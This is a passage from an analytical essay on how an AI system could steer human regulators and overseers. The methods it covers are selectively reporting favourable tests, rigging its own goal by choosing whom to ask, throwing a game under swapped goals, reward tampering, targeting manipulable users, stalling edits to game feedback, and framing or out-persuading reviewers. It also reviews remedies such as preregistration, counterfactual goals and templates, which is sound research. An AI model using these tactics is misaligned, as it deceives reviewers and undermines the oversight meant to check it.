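The limit also fails if the regulator doesn't know which requests the system considered or dropped. Suppose a drug is useless, and each test of it has a 5% chance of a false positive. If 20 independent tests are run, the chance that at least one comes out positive is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, and the system can report that one truthfully.

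Suppose each test also has an 80% chance of detecting a drug that works. A regulator who sees one positive result and thinks it was the only test will calculate that 240 working drugs and 35 useless ones would get such a result, for a posterior of 87%. With 20 attempts, though, practically all 300 working drugs would produce a positive, and so would about 449 of the 700 useless ones. The correct posterior is 40%, which is too low for approval. Although nothing the mistaken regulator read was false, it approves about 75% of all drugs, well above the limit of 60%.

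A drug company can run a trial and withhold the results. A system with a request channel can't do quite the same, because people carry out every test and know that it happened. But it can take the data from one trial of 400 patients, compare the groups by age, sex, symptom and week, and mention only the comparison that came out well. These comparisons would overlap, so the 64% figure would be only a rough guide. The system might also send requests to several reviewers who never talk to each other, or predict how each possible trial would turn out and never request the ones likely to go badly.

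When everyone knows what the persuader wants and can verify what it reports, the textbook defence is to treat anything missing as bad news. Brocas and Carrillo show that the persuader then gains nothing by hiding results, though it still has influence because it decides when to stop gathering evidence. The defence is harder to use when the decision-maker can't tell whether anything is missing. Lou (2023), in *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure*, models this situation with a persuader who can prove each result but cannot prove that there are no others.

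People seem to be only partly capable of this suspicion. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in which a sender saw a number of true signals about a hidden value and could show a receiver one of them, or up to three. The receiver then tried to guess the value accurately, while the sender wanted the guess to be high. In some versions the sender had only as many signals as they could show, and in others they had 10 or 50. Receivers became more sceptical as the number of available signals grew, but their guesses were still too high.

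Those receivers were in a better position than most reviewers because they knew how many signals the sender had to choose from. Farina and colleagues also found that requiring senders to show the full permitted number of signals would do little when many are available, since senders already show that many and pick the best ones. So requiring a system to always report three findings wouldn't help much. A minority of senders refused to show misleadingly good signals when the true value was low, but an AI can't be relied on to do the same.

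### Registering requests in advance

The obvious remedy is to write down each request before anyone collects the data, along with the planned analysis and when testing will stop. Medicine already does this. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that major biomedical journals consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling any patients. The remedy suits a request channel because every request passes through people, who can keep a log that the system cannot edit.

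Registration would deal directly with the 20 tests. Strømland's *Preregistration and reproducibility* shows that selective reporting makes effects look much larger than they are when studies are too small to detect them reliably, and argues that registration could prevent this. Maziarz's *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?* accepts that registration makes it harder to search the data for a publishable result, but objects that it doesn't change scientists' incentives. According to Felgenhauer's *Experimentation and Manipulation with Preregistration* (2021), a scientist who can no longer search the data may fake a study instead, which is worse. Faking would be harder for a system whose data come from other people, although it could still misreport its own analysis.

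Making all tests public can reduce the amount of testing. Herresthal (2022), in *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, analyses a case where a drug is already on sale and the regulator leans towards keeping it there. The company has a lower safety standard than the regulator, but would also withdraw the drug if it were certainly unsafe. If all tests are public, a company with a much lower standard stops testing early, because a few mildly bad results might persuade the regulator to withdraw a drug that the company still wants to sell. If tests are private, the company keeps testing and withdraws the drug if it finds a serious danger. Secrecy can therefore leave both sides better off when they disagree a lot, but a public registry of tests helps the regulator when they disagree only a little.

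This result is theoretical, with no field data to support it, and it depends on the company caring whether the drug is safe. A system that favoured approval regardless would never volunteer unfavourable results, so the regulator would gain nothing by letting it test in secret. But Herresthal's model is a useful warning that a system might respond to registration by asking for less evidence. Reviewers would then need the power to order tests that the system hasn't requested.

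Registration can't record the requests that a system considered but never made. It also brings approvals back under the 60% limit but doesn't lower that limit, which already assumes full disclosure, since the judge knew every detail of the prosecutor's investigation from the start. To get below 60%, the regulator has to do more than keep a record, such as choosing the trial design and stopping point itself.

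### How well current models choose experiments

All of these methods require skill at choosing experiments, and the best AI models now have a good deal of it. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested 20 models on eight open-ended problems in AI research, using a setup much like a request channel. Each model could only describe experiments and read reports of the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, ran them. They also gave 24 human experts the same coding agent and computing budget, and compared each model with the best human attempt at each problem.

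The top model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, so it needed less than half the computing time to reach a comparable score. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, and the figure covers only seven of the eight problems because the model refused one. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

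In a side experiment, Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the results of 1,173 experiments before seeing them. The best models closed about half the gap between simply repeating the previous score and the most accurate prediction that the randomness in the results allows. A system that can do this has some ability to avoid requesting experiments whose results would go against it, at least in machine learning.

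The models still had weaknesses. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, although with so few problems this could be chance. Drug approval and most other public decisions also lack a clean score. Models were worse than the experts at telling real effects from luck. In the strongest human runs, the experts first measured how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. A regulator relying on such a system could approve a useless drug because of a lucky result, even if the system had not steered the decision.

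*rTaste* (2026) studied the small experiments that models propose after reading a recent paper, and found that most were sound but few opened a new direction. The models differed more in the kind of experiment they proposed than in how often their experiments were sound. Two systems could therefore send reviewers only sound requests and still lead them to look at different things.

TasteVal measures skill, not an intention to steer. The models were trying to get the highest score, and had no preferred verdict or anyone to persuade. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, come closer to testing a model with an aim of its own, because they told models which opinion to promote and measured how far a listener's opinion shifted. Stronger models shifted it further, and training improved even a small model considerably. But the listener was another language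 model, and 45 human participants only judged whether its changes of mind looked reasonable. The persuaders also wrote messages instead of choosing investigations, so the results are better evidence about argument than about the prosecutor's method.

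## Can a system choose its own goal by choosing whom to ask?

In the drug example, whether the drug works is a matter of fact, which limits how far honest evidence can move a rational regulator. Other questions have no factual answer. If a system asks people what it should try to achieve and treats the first answer as final, it may be able to choose its goal by choosing whom to ask.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues worked out when this can happen in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020). Their system has several possible goals, each with a reward function (a rule that scores outcomes). It learns from people which one to adopt, but while it is learning, it is already trying to score as highly as possible by whichever one it ends up with.

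### The child and the parents

The main example is a child choosing between two careers. Succeeding is easier as a banker than as a doctor, so the child will score 10 as a banker but only 1 as a doctor. The child asks one parent which to become, and the answer is final. What the child can achieve by choosing which parent to ask depends on what it believes about its parents.

| What the child believes | Chance that the mother says "banker" | Chance that the father says "banker" | Type of learning |
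|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

A learning process is uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts about the world, so that the learner can discover the goal but not change it. For example, if a child's parents already agree on what the goal should be, the child can't change it by choosing which parent to ask.

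A process is riggable if the learner can change the expected result through its choice of actions or questions. For example, a child who knows that its parents disagree about its career will ask the mother, because it scores 10 if it asks her and 1 if it asks the father. The child chooses its own career by choosing which parent to ask, even though both would answer honestly and nobody pressures them.

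The child doesn't need to be certain of the answers. If the mother is 70% likely to say banker and the father 40%, asking her is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 7.3 points on average and asking him is worth 4.6. Similarly, a system that can roughly predict what patients and insurers want from a drug has a reason to survey whichever group would give it the easier job.

A process is unriggable if the learner's expected goal is the same whatever it does. With two parents and two careers, this means

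P(banker | ask the mother) = P(banker | ask the father).

The regulator's beliefs obey a similar rule, since they must average out to the prior whichever trial the system requests. When all four combinations of answers are equally likely, the child passes this test. But if the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the child's goal still depends entirely on which parent it asks, although it can't tell in advance which career either will name.

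### Throwing a chess game

An agent can manipulate even an unriggable process, as Armstrong and colleagues show with a game of chess. A coin flip decides whether the agent plays white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the flip, the agent may swap the two goals without swapping the sides. The process is unriggable because there is a 50% chance that the agent's goal will be a win for white whether or not it swaps. But if it swaps, its goal is for its opponent to win. Losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the goals and then deliberately loses.

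Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable. Conversely, any unriggable process leads to the same behaviour as some uninfluenceable one, provided that the set of possible worlds is large enough. But the matching process can be very odd. For the child who thinks all four combinations equally likely, it includes a world where both parents say banker and the child's goal is one and a half times the banker's score minus half the doctor's. This goal gives the correct averages, but neither parent asked for it. The theorem therefore offers little reassurance to a designer who has checked only that the average stays fixed.

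### Losing under every goal

A riggable learner may even do something that is worse under every goal it is considering. Suppose that asking the mother loses the child one point. Asking the father would then be better for either career, giving a banker 10 points instead of 9 and a doctor 1 point instead of 0. The child asks the mother anyway, because it would rather be a banker with 9 points than a doctor with 1. It would do the same for any penalty below nine points.

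Not every riggable learner makes such a sacrifice. But Armstrong and colleagues prove that for any riggable process, the original goals can be replaced with others so that the learner's best strategy is certain to do worse than another strategy would under all of the new goals. An unriggable learner never makes this sacrifice. With a request channel, the sacrifice might be a long and expensive survey that neither patients nor insurers wanted, which the system requests because it expects a convenient answer.

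### The counterfactual repair

The proposed repair makes the goal depend on what people would have said if the system had behaved in some fixed way. Armstrong and colleagues use the example of a goal written in an envelope. An agent can't influence its goal if people tell it to pursue the one they put in the envelope an hour ago, but it can write its own if they tell it to pursue whatever the envelope will contain in an hour. They could instead tell it to pursue the goal that the envelope would have contained in an hour if they had never switched the agent on. The agent could still write a message, but it would gain nothing, because it couldn't learn from that message what people would otherwise have written.

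They tested this in a gridworld, a simulated world of four squares by three. The father stands one square west of the agent's starting point and the mother two squares east. Money, worth 10 points to a banker, is just to the north, and a stethoscope, worth 1 point to a doctor, is just to the south. The agent loses 0.1 points with each move. The first parent the agent reaches determines its goal, and an agent that asks neither parent gives each goal half weight.

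A standard agent learned its goal in this way. A "counterfactual" agent's goal was whatever the mother would have said if the agent had walked straight to her, whether or not it did. Both agents learned their strategies by trial and error, in 1,000 training runs for each set of beliefs about the parents. The experimenters treated the mother's answer as the correct goal.

| The parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Its score by its own reckoning | Its score by the correct goal | Counterfactual agent's score |
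|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both agree, either answer equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother is certain to say banker, the standard agent walks to her and back for an answer it could have predicted, because only her actual answer makes it a banker, while the counterfactual agent goes straight to the money. When both parents would say doctor, the standard agent avoids them, because asking either would replace half of the banker's 10 points with a doctor's single point. It therefore makes no requests for a reviewer to examine.

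These experiments illustrate the mathematics more than they test it. The world has twelve squares, and the rewards give the agent a large incentive to choose its goal this way. The counterfactual agent's good scores also depend on the experimenters' decision that the mother is the right person to ask. The repair moves that choice from the agent to people, who in the drug example would have to decide beforehand whether patients or insurers should settle the goal.

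Another cost is that people would find it hard to change their minds. This seems to me more serious than it may sound.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs. An uninfluenceable goal therefore has to be right from the start, but people often discover what is wrong with a goal by watching a system pursue it. An uninfluenceable goal can also be bad. For example, an agent with the fixed goal of making people smile could drug them to achieve it, even though it can't change the goal.

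### Who should choose the people?

The parent example treats each answer as final, but an answer can also serve as evidence. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes people who supply evidence about some fact from people who have the authority to settle a question. If answers are evidence, it makes sense to ask whoever knows most, and a child with two conflicting answers should weigh them against each other. Coyne argues that if answers carry authority, the people who give them should be a random or representative sample of the population. A system that picks its own respondents undermines that authority, even if it never misreports an answer.

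A lottery run by people would stop the child from choosing which parent to ask. The child could still refuse to ask either one, like the gridworld agent that avoided both parents, so people would need to hold the survey even if the system didn't request it.

Random selection can hurt performance. In *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023), an agent that could choose which teacher to question about conference recommendations consistently earned more than an agent whose teachers were chosen at random, which typically failed to find the best option. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, likewise treats the choice of respondent as a way to learn more from a limited budget. It describes a common model in which people share one reward function but differ in how reliably their answers reflect it. Letting the system choose whom to ask looks fairly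 safe if that model is right, but it is much riskier if people want different things.

### Learning the goal first

Many developers could reply that their systems don't learn a goal while pursuing it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a language model's answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer. After that, they train the language model to score highly on the reward model. If whatever chooses the questions gains nothing from an easy goal, it has no reason to favour the mother over the father. This is a good objection, and Armstrong and colleagues accept that the two stages are usually separate.

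*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) proposes agents that learn continually over long periods and have reward functions that adapt to user feedback. If a user asked for help with fitness, the reward function would combine heart rate, sleep and steps, then change as the user reported how satisfied they were. This would let people correct a bad goal, but it would also give a far-sighted agent a reason to influence what they report.

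In another approach, the assistance game, an assistant helps a person while working out what that person wants. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues argue in *AssistanceZero* (2025) that this removes incentives for deception found in RLHF. The goal belongs to the person from the start, much as it does when the child's parents agree. The process should therefore be uninfluenceable if the person has a settled goal and the assistant correctly models how people express their goals. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues give efficient learning methods for a repeated version in which the assistant sees only the person's actions.

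Developers can also blur the two stages by repeating them quickly. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, retrains its Composer model on users' reactions as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that this made users 3% less likely to send a dissatisfied follow-up. But Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the fall in editing and changed the reward function. Composer was exploiting a flawed reward function rather than choosing a new goal, but it did so by asking for information, and each request could have looked sensible to the user.

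### Models that shape their own feedback

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to win approval from simulated users. The model couldn't choose whom to ask, but it learned to recognise users who would reward harmful advice from their descriptions, even when they made up only 2% of the total. It gave those users harmful advice and treated the others properly. Filtering the training conversations with another model helped in some cases and led to subtler manipulation in others.

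The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) discusses a more direct form of influence, in which models rewrite their own reward functions. In a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, models that had trained on a series of increasingly easy-to-cheat tasks later did this less than 1% of the time, without any training to do so. The review cautions that such a series of tasks may not arise naturally.

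Separating the two stages doesn't prevent every kind of influence, because in RLHF the model being trained usually writes the answers that people compare. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a model to answer prompts containing "can you" with either good answers that mentioned AI or poor answers that did not. Another model, standing in for human judges, ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness and preferred the good ones. People surveyed had the same preference. The reward model trained on these rankings learned to favour mentions of AI as well as quality. Further training with this reward model raised the share of answers mentioning AI from 19% to 100%.

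The method also amplified brand promotion, political propaganda and a tendency to ask for more information or resources. The bias grew because the biased answers were better, and it stopped growing when Hahm and colleagues made biased and unbiased answers about equally good. It could grow without the model planning to influence its training or the judges liking the bias.

Using an independent judge didn't solve the problem. Four outside reward models didn't favour mentions of AI in otherwise similar answers, but they still picked the biased answers because those were better. Diluting the data may not help much either, since the bias grew even when only 5% of the comparisons favoured it. Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the link between quality and bias into their model, and they leave open whether ordinary training would produce one.

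People's answers also depend on the training they get beforehand. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people to compare a simulated vehicle's routes by a particular rule, and the participants' stated preferences moved towards that rule. The researchers wanted more useful training data and left the underlying scoring of the routes unchanged. The effect disappeared when participants had to apply the rule to a new kind of task, possibly because they were tired.

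## Does the wording of a request or a result change what people do?

A system that can't choose which evidence people gather, or whom they ask, may still be able to choose its words. Suppose that in a trial of the drug, 180 of 200 treated patients stay well, compared with 160 of 200 on a placebo. If the system requested this trial because it expected a good result, it has steered by its choice of evidence. If it reports 190 patients instead of 180, it has lied. But it can also use framing, which means presenting the same facts in different words. For example, it can write "10% of treated patients relapsed, compared with 20% on the placebo" instead of "90% stayed well, compared with 80%". An auditor could catch the lie by checking the records, but would find that both of these sentences are accurate.

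### Lives saved and lives lost

The best-known framing experiment appears in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). University students answered a questionnaire about a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between saving 200 people for certain and taking a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, with a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose to save 200 for certain. Another group of 155 chose between the same two programmes described in terms of deaths, with either 400 people dying for certain or a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain option, although saving 200 people out of 600 is the same as losing 400.

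Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses, and each further life saved or lost counts for slightly less than the one before. A later version of the theory, set out in Kühberger's *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (2023), gives a gain of x the value x^0.88. Saving 200 lives for certain is then worth 200^0.88, or about 106, and the gamble is worth 600^0.88 / 3, or about 93, so people choose the certain option. When the same options are described as deaths, 400 certain deaths count as about 195 and a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths counts as about 186, so people gamble. The full theory also adjusts the probabilities and gives losses about twice the weight of gains.

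Framing affects experts too. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982) asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some read that 90 of 100 people live through surgery and all 100 live through radiation. Others read that 10 die from surgery and none from radiation. Tversky and Kahneman (1986) reported in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* that 18% of those given the survival figures preferred radiation, compared with 44% of those given the death figures. The effect was no smaller for experienced physicians than for patients.

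### How large and reliable the effect is

Other researchers have replicated the disease problem many times, usually with a smaller effect than the original. Kühberger reports that across more than 40 studies of similar problems, 63% of people chose a certain gain and 41% chose a certain loss. That gap of 22 percentage points is less than half the 50 points that Tversky and Kahneman found. Selective publication doesn't seem to explain the effect, because the Many Labs project counted the results of every participating laboratory and still found an effect size of 0.60 (a difference of 0.6 standard deviations between the two groups). A survey of over 100,000 people in 49 countries found an effect of about the same size.

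Framing has much less influence on what people do later. Messages that stress the benefits of doing something are only about 0.1 of a standard deviation apart in persuasiveness from messages that stress the drawbacks of not doing it. In a review of 25 studies on food, describing a product in positive terms had a large effect on people's attitudes (0.82) and almost none on their intentions (0.05). The regulator can take only limited comfort from this, because approving a drug is a choice on paper, much like the choice in the disease problem.

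*Replication Rate, Framing, and Format Affect Attitudes and Decisions about Science Claims* comes closer to the regulator's task. In one of its experiments, people chose between two drugs after reading how often a finding had replicated. When the rate was 92%, one drug had the support of 93% of people given positive wording but only 42% of those given negative wording. When the rate was 8%, 62% of people given positive wording still supported that drug, a drop of 31 points. The wording therefore affected choices more than the replication rate did, although each group had only about 50 people.

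There is less evidence on the wording of requests, and it is less worrying. *Ethical Acceptability of Postrandomization Consent in Pragmatic Clinical Trials* tested whether framing would change people's advice to an ethics board about a proposed leukaemia trial. The researchers expected an effect, but 76.8% recommended approval with one framing and 74.3% with the other, which was not a significant difference. A second scenario, about a diabetes trial, showed no significant difference either.

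*A systematic review of risk communication in clinical trials* describes an experiment in which 584 people read a consent form for an imaginary trial. Those told that benefit was "not guaranteed" expected more improvement than those told there was a "very small chance" of benefit, but they were not significantly more willing to join. The two phrases don't mean the same thing, because a benefit that is not guaranteed may still be likely.

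### Questions that change the answers

Many requests are questions for people to answer, so the wording of a request can also affect the data. Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students seven films of traffic accidents and asked how fast the cars were going, using a different verb for each group of nine. Students estimated 40.8 miles per hour on average when the verb was "smashed" and 31.8 when it was "contacted". The students had little idea of the true speeds. For four crashes staged at 20 to 40 miles per hour, their average estimates all fell between 36 and 40.

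In a second experiment, 150 students watched a film of another accident and came back a week later to answer more questions, including whether they had seen any broken glass, though the film showed none. Of the 50 students who had earlier read "smashed", 16 said they had seen some, compared with 7 of the 50 who had read "hit" and 6 of the 50 who had not been asked about speed. The numbers are small, but the word seems to have changed what the students remembered, or at least what they were willing to report. Loftus (1975) describes the effect of an even smaller change in wording. Witnesses were more likely to report having seen a thing if the question referred to "the" thing instead of "a" thing, whether or not it had been in the film.

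Whether this counts as framing is debatable. "Smashed" suggests a violent crash, and "the" suggests that the thing existed, so a witness could reasonably take either word as a hint from somebody who knows more. Either way, a system that writes a questionnaire can use the effect, for example by having the doctors ask patients "How much better do you feel?" instead of "Do you feel better, worse or the same?"

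A placebo group gives some protection against a leading question, which should raise both groups' answers by a similar amount and leave the difference between them roughly intact. A survey of people who already take the drug lacks this protection. Even if the answers were reported honestly, a regulator who didn't know how much the question had inflated them would give them too much weight.

### Does being asked change behaviour?

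Some psychologists have argued that even a neutrally worded question can change behaviour. For example, asking people whether they intend to give blood might make them more likely to do it, perhaps by bringing the subject to mind. If this effect were strong, an AI could promote any behaviour by requesting surveys about it.

*The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 published tests and found an average effect of 0.24. If half of a group would have done something anyway, an effect of that size would raise the share to roughly 60%. But Rodrigues, French and Sniehotta (2016), in a commentary under the same title, noted that their own review had reached a different conclusion, and they saw only a limited case for using such questions in public health.

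Later trials have strengthened their doubts. Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020), in *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, combined 43 randomised studies with more than 104,000 participants and found an effect of 0.06, which would raise a share of 50% to about 52%. They also found signs that studies with positive results were more likely to be published. The average effect was 0.09 in the 37 studies without a protocol registered in advance. In the six studies with one, which included well over half of the participants, it was −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. Miles and colleagues still regard the effect as real but small, partly because it also appears in the studies with the lowest risk of bias.

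Wording seems to be the weakest way for a system to steer what people do. A request for a pilot scheme, such as the free bus passes, is much more likely to change behaviour, because the scheme gives people something besides a question.

### AI interviewers

Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, applied Loftus's methods to AI. They showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery and divided them into four groups. One group went straight to a memory test. The other three first answered 25 questions, given by a form, a chatbot with a fixed script, or a chatbot that used a language model to respond to each answer. Five of the questions contained something false. One implied that the robbers had come by car, when they had walked.

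| How people answered the questions | False memories straight afterwards | False memories a week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions before the test | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot with a fixed script | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot with a language model | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The percentages are shares of the five false details. The small difference between the form and the scripted chatbot could easily be chance, so it didn't seem to matter much that the questions came from a machine. The language model did matter, probably because Chan and colleagues had told it to agree with whatever people answered and elaborate on it. Someone who accepted that there was a car would read that they were right and that the camera had probably recorded it. A week later, people in this group were also more confident in their false memories than people who had answered no questions.

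The experiment is better evidence about false statements and flattery than about framing. An honest request channel would allow neither, and a reviewer who had seen the video could have removed the five questions. But the reviewer of a real request often doesn't know what happened. If the system is asking to find out how the robbers arrived, it may be that nobody yet knows the detail about the car is false.

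### The drug example in two wordings

The table gives one request and one result from the drug example, each in two equivalent wordings. The request is for another trial, whose risks the reviewer has to weigh.

| | Wording that favours the drug | Wording that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "So far, 97% of patients have had no serious side effect." | "So far, 3% of patients have had a serious side effect." |
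| Result | "10% of patients on the drug relapsed, compared with 20% on the placebo." | "90% of patients on the drug stayed well, compared with 80% on the placebo." |

A system that favours approving a drug would report its harm by how many patients escaped it and its benefit by how many relapsed. The relapse figures make it clear that the drug halved the risk, much as radiation looked better when McNeil and colleagues described its results in terms of deaths rather than survival. Both statements are true, and a reviewer might not notice that the report had switched from counting healthy patients to counting sick ones.

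Nobody has measured how far such wording would move a drug regulator, but even a modest shift could matter because it would add to what the system can achieve by choosing the evidence. Suppose that favourable wording leads the regulator to approve at 40% confidence instead of 50%. The limit on approvals then rises from 60% to 0.3/0.4, or 75%. Of 1,000 drugs, the regulator could approve all 300 that work and 450 that don't, and would be right about only 550. Rejecting every drug without a trial would have been right 700 times, so adding favourable wording can leave the regulator worse off than having no evidence, which choice of evidence alone can't do to a rational regulator.

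### What a template can fix

The system could supply only the numbers, and people could put them into a fixed template, so that the system no longer chooses the wording. The template would give every description the same standard form. Tversky and Kahneman pointed out that framing effects would disappear if people converted every description into such a form before choosing, but that people don't do this by themselves.

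Part of the framing effect comes from incomplete descriptions, which a template can easily correct. "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400, and some readers take it to mean at least 200. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, tested 1,697 American adults on problems about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. With the usual wording, 24% chose the gamble when the problem was about gains and 48% when it was about losses. With every outcome spelled out, the figures were 25% and 35%. Spelling out the outcomes removed more than half of the effect but left a gap of ten points. Many earlier, smaller studies had found no gap with such complete descriptions.

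The remaining gap may come from the words themselves. DeKay's complete descriptions still used "saved" and "not saved" for one group, and "die" and "do not die" for the other. In a 2001 study by Druckman that Kühberger describes, the certain option used both wordings (200 people would be saved and 400 would die), and the framing effect disappeared. So the best template probably gives every outcome and uses both wordings, for example "90% stayed well and 10% relapsed, compared with 80% and 20%."

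A second, independent wording could serve much the same purpose if its author works from the data rather than the system's report. The regulator could also test whether the wording matters by giving each version to half of a panel. If the two halves' votes differed by more than chance would explain, that would show that the decision depended on the wording.

A template that describes outcomes in only one way is less helpful. About 18% of people would choose radiation if every hospital described lung cancer treatments by survival, and about 44% would if every hospital described them by deaths. Either rule would stop a system from switching between the two descriptions, but neither percentage is obviously the right one, and the system's lost influence would pass to the template's author.

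Whoever reports a risk also has to choose a scale. According to *What do we know about communicating risk*, patients with high blood pressure rarely refused treatment when they read the relative reduction in their risk, but 23% refused when they read the absolute reduction and 56% when they read their personal chance of benefiting. This difference is partly due to missing information, since a treatment that halves a risk may reduce it from 20% to 10% or from two in a million to one in a million. Replacing percentages with counts may not remove the effect of wording. In the experiment on replication rates, even when the rate appeared as four out of ten, 82% favoured the drug with positive wording and 36% with negative wording.

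No template can ensure that the right numbers go into it. In McNeil and colleagues' figures, 77 of every 100 patients were alive one year after radiation, compared with 68 after surgery, but at five years more surgery patients were alive (34 compared with 22). A form with space for only one of these time points would favour one treatment, even if its wording were neutral. Requests are also harder to standardise than results, because a system that proposes a new kind of experiment has to explain in free text what it is and why anyone should run it.

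A system could also influence reviewers by how it divides a decision into separate requests. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices together, the first between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and the second between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. The sure gain and the risky loss were chosen by 73%, and together they give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the opposite pair, which is $10 better whatever happens, with a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. When they added up the amounts and offered the two pairs as a single choice to another group, all 86 people took the better one. A reviewer who approves two requests on different days could make the same mistake, even if both are worded neutrally, unless someone adds them together.

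## How persuasive are AI systems, and does slowing them down help?

A template can control how a system words a result, but a system that exchanges messages with a reviewer can also argue, answer objections and keep bringing up new facts. The AI-box games couldn't show how often this works. Researchers have since measured AI persuasion on a much larger scale, mostly in conversations about politics with members of the public.

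### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled people who had strong incentives to win. Its four preregistered experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a partner who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

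The human persuaders included 132 ordinary online workers, 87 laypeople who had ranked highest in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 19 professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. They also included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

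| Human persuaders | Shift in attitude compared with the control group | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

AI shifted attitudes by about 12.9 points on average. (The AI that competed with the coached debaters did slightly better, so their row adds up to more.) Of the people who began by opposing the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with between 24% and 34% after talking to a person, depending on which group that person belonged to. Once the researchers allowed for chance, none of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments was more persuasive than the average AI.

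In eight hours of coaching, 43 of the debaters used a tool that showed them how well each of their past conversations had worked and what the AI would have said in their place. They then made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. People received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The sum is small, but people were giving up their own money, so it is harder to argue that they were only telling the researchers what they wanted to hear.

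### Slowing the AI down

Coaching could not make debaters write as much or as quickly as the AI. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues had some people talk to an AI limited to roughly human length and speed. They aimed for replies of 51 words after 92 seconds, and the actual replies averaged 55 words. With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

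This is good evidence that the AI's lead over experts came from its throughput, because participants were randomly assigned to the fast or slow AI. But the slow AI still shifted attitudes by about 9.7 points, roughly 70% of the full-speed effect and as much as the best group of people in the study. A regulator who slowed a system down this much would still leave it about as persuasive as a champion debater who had prepared for weeks.

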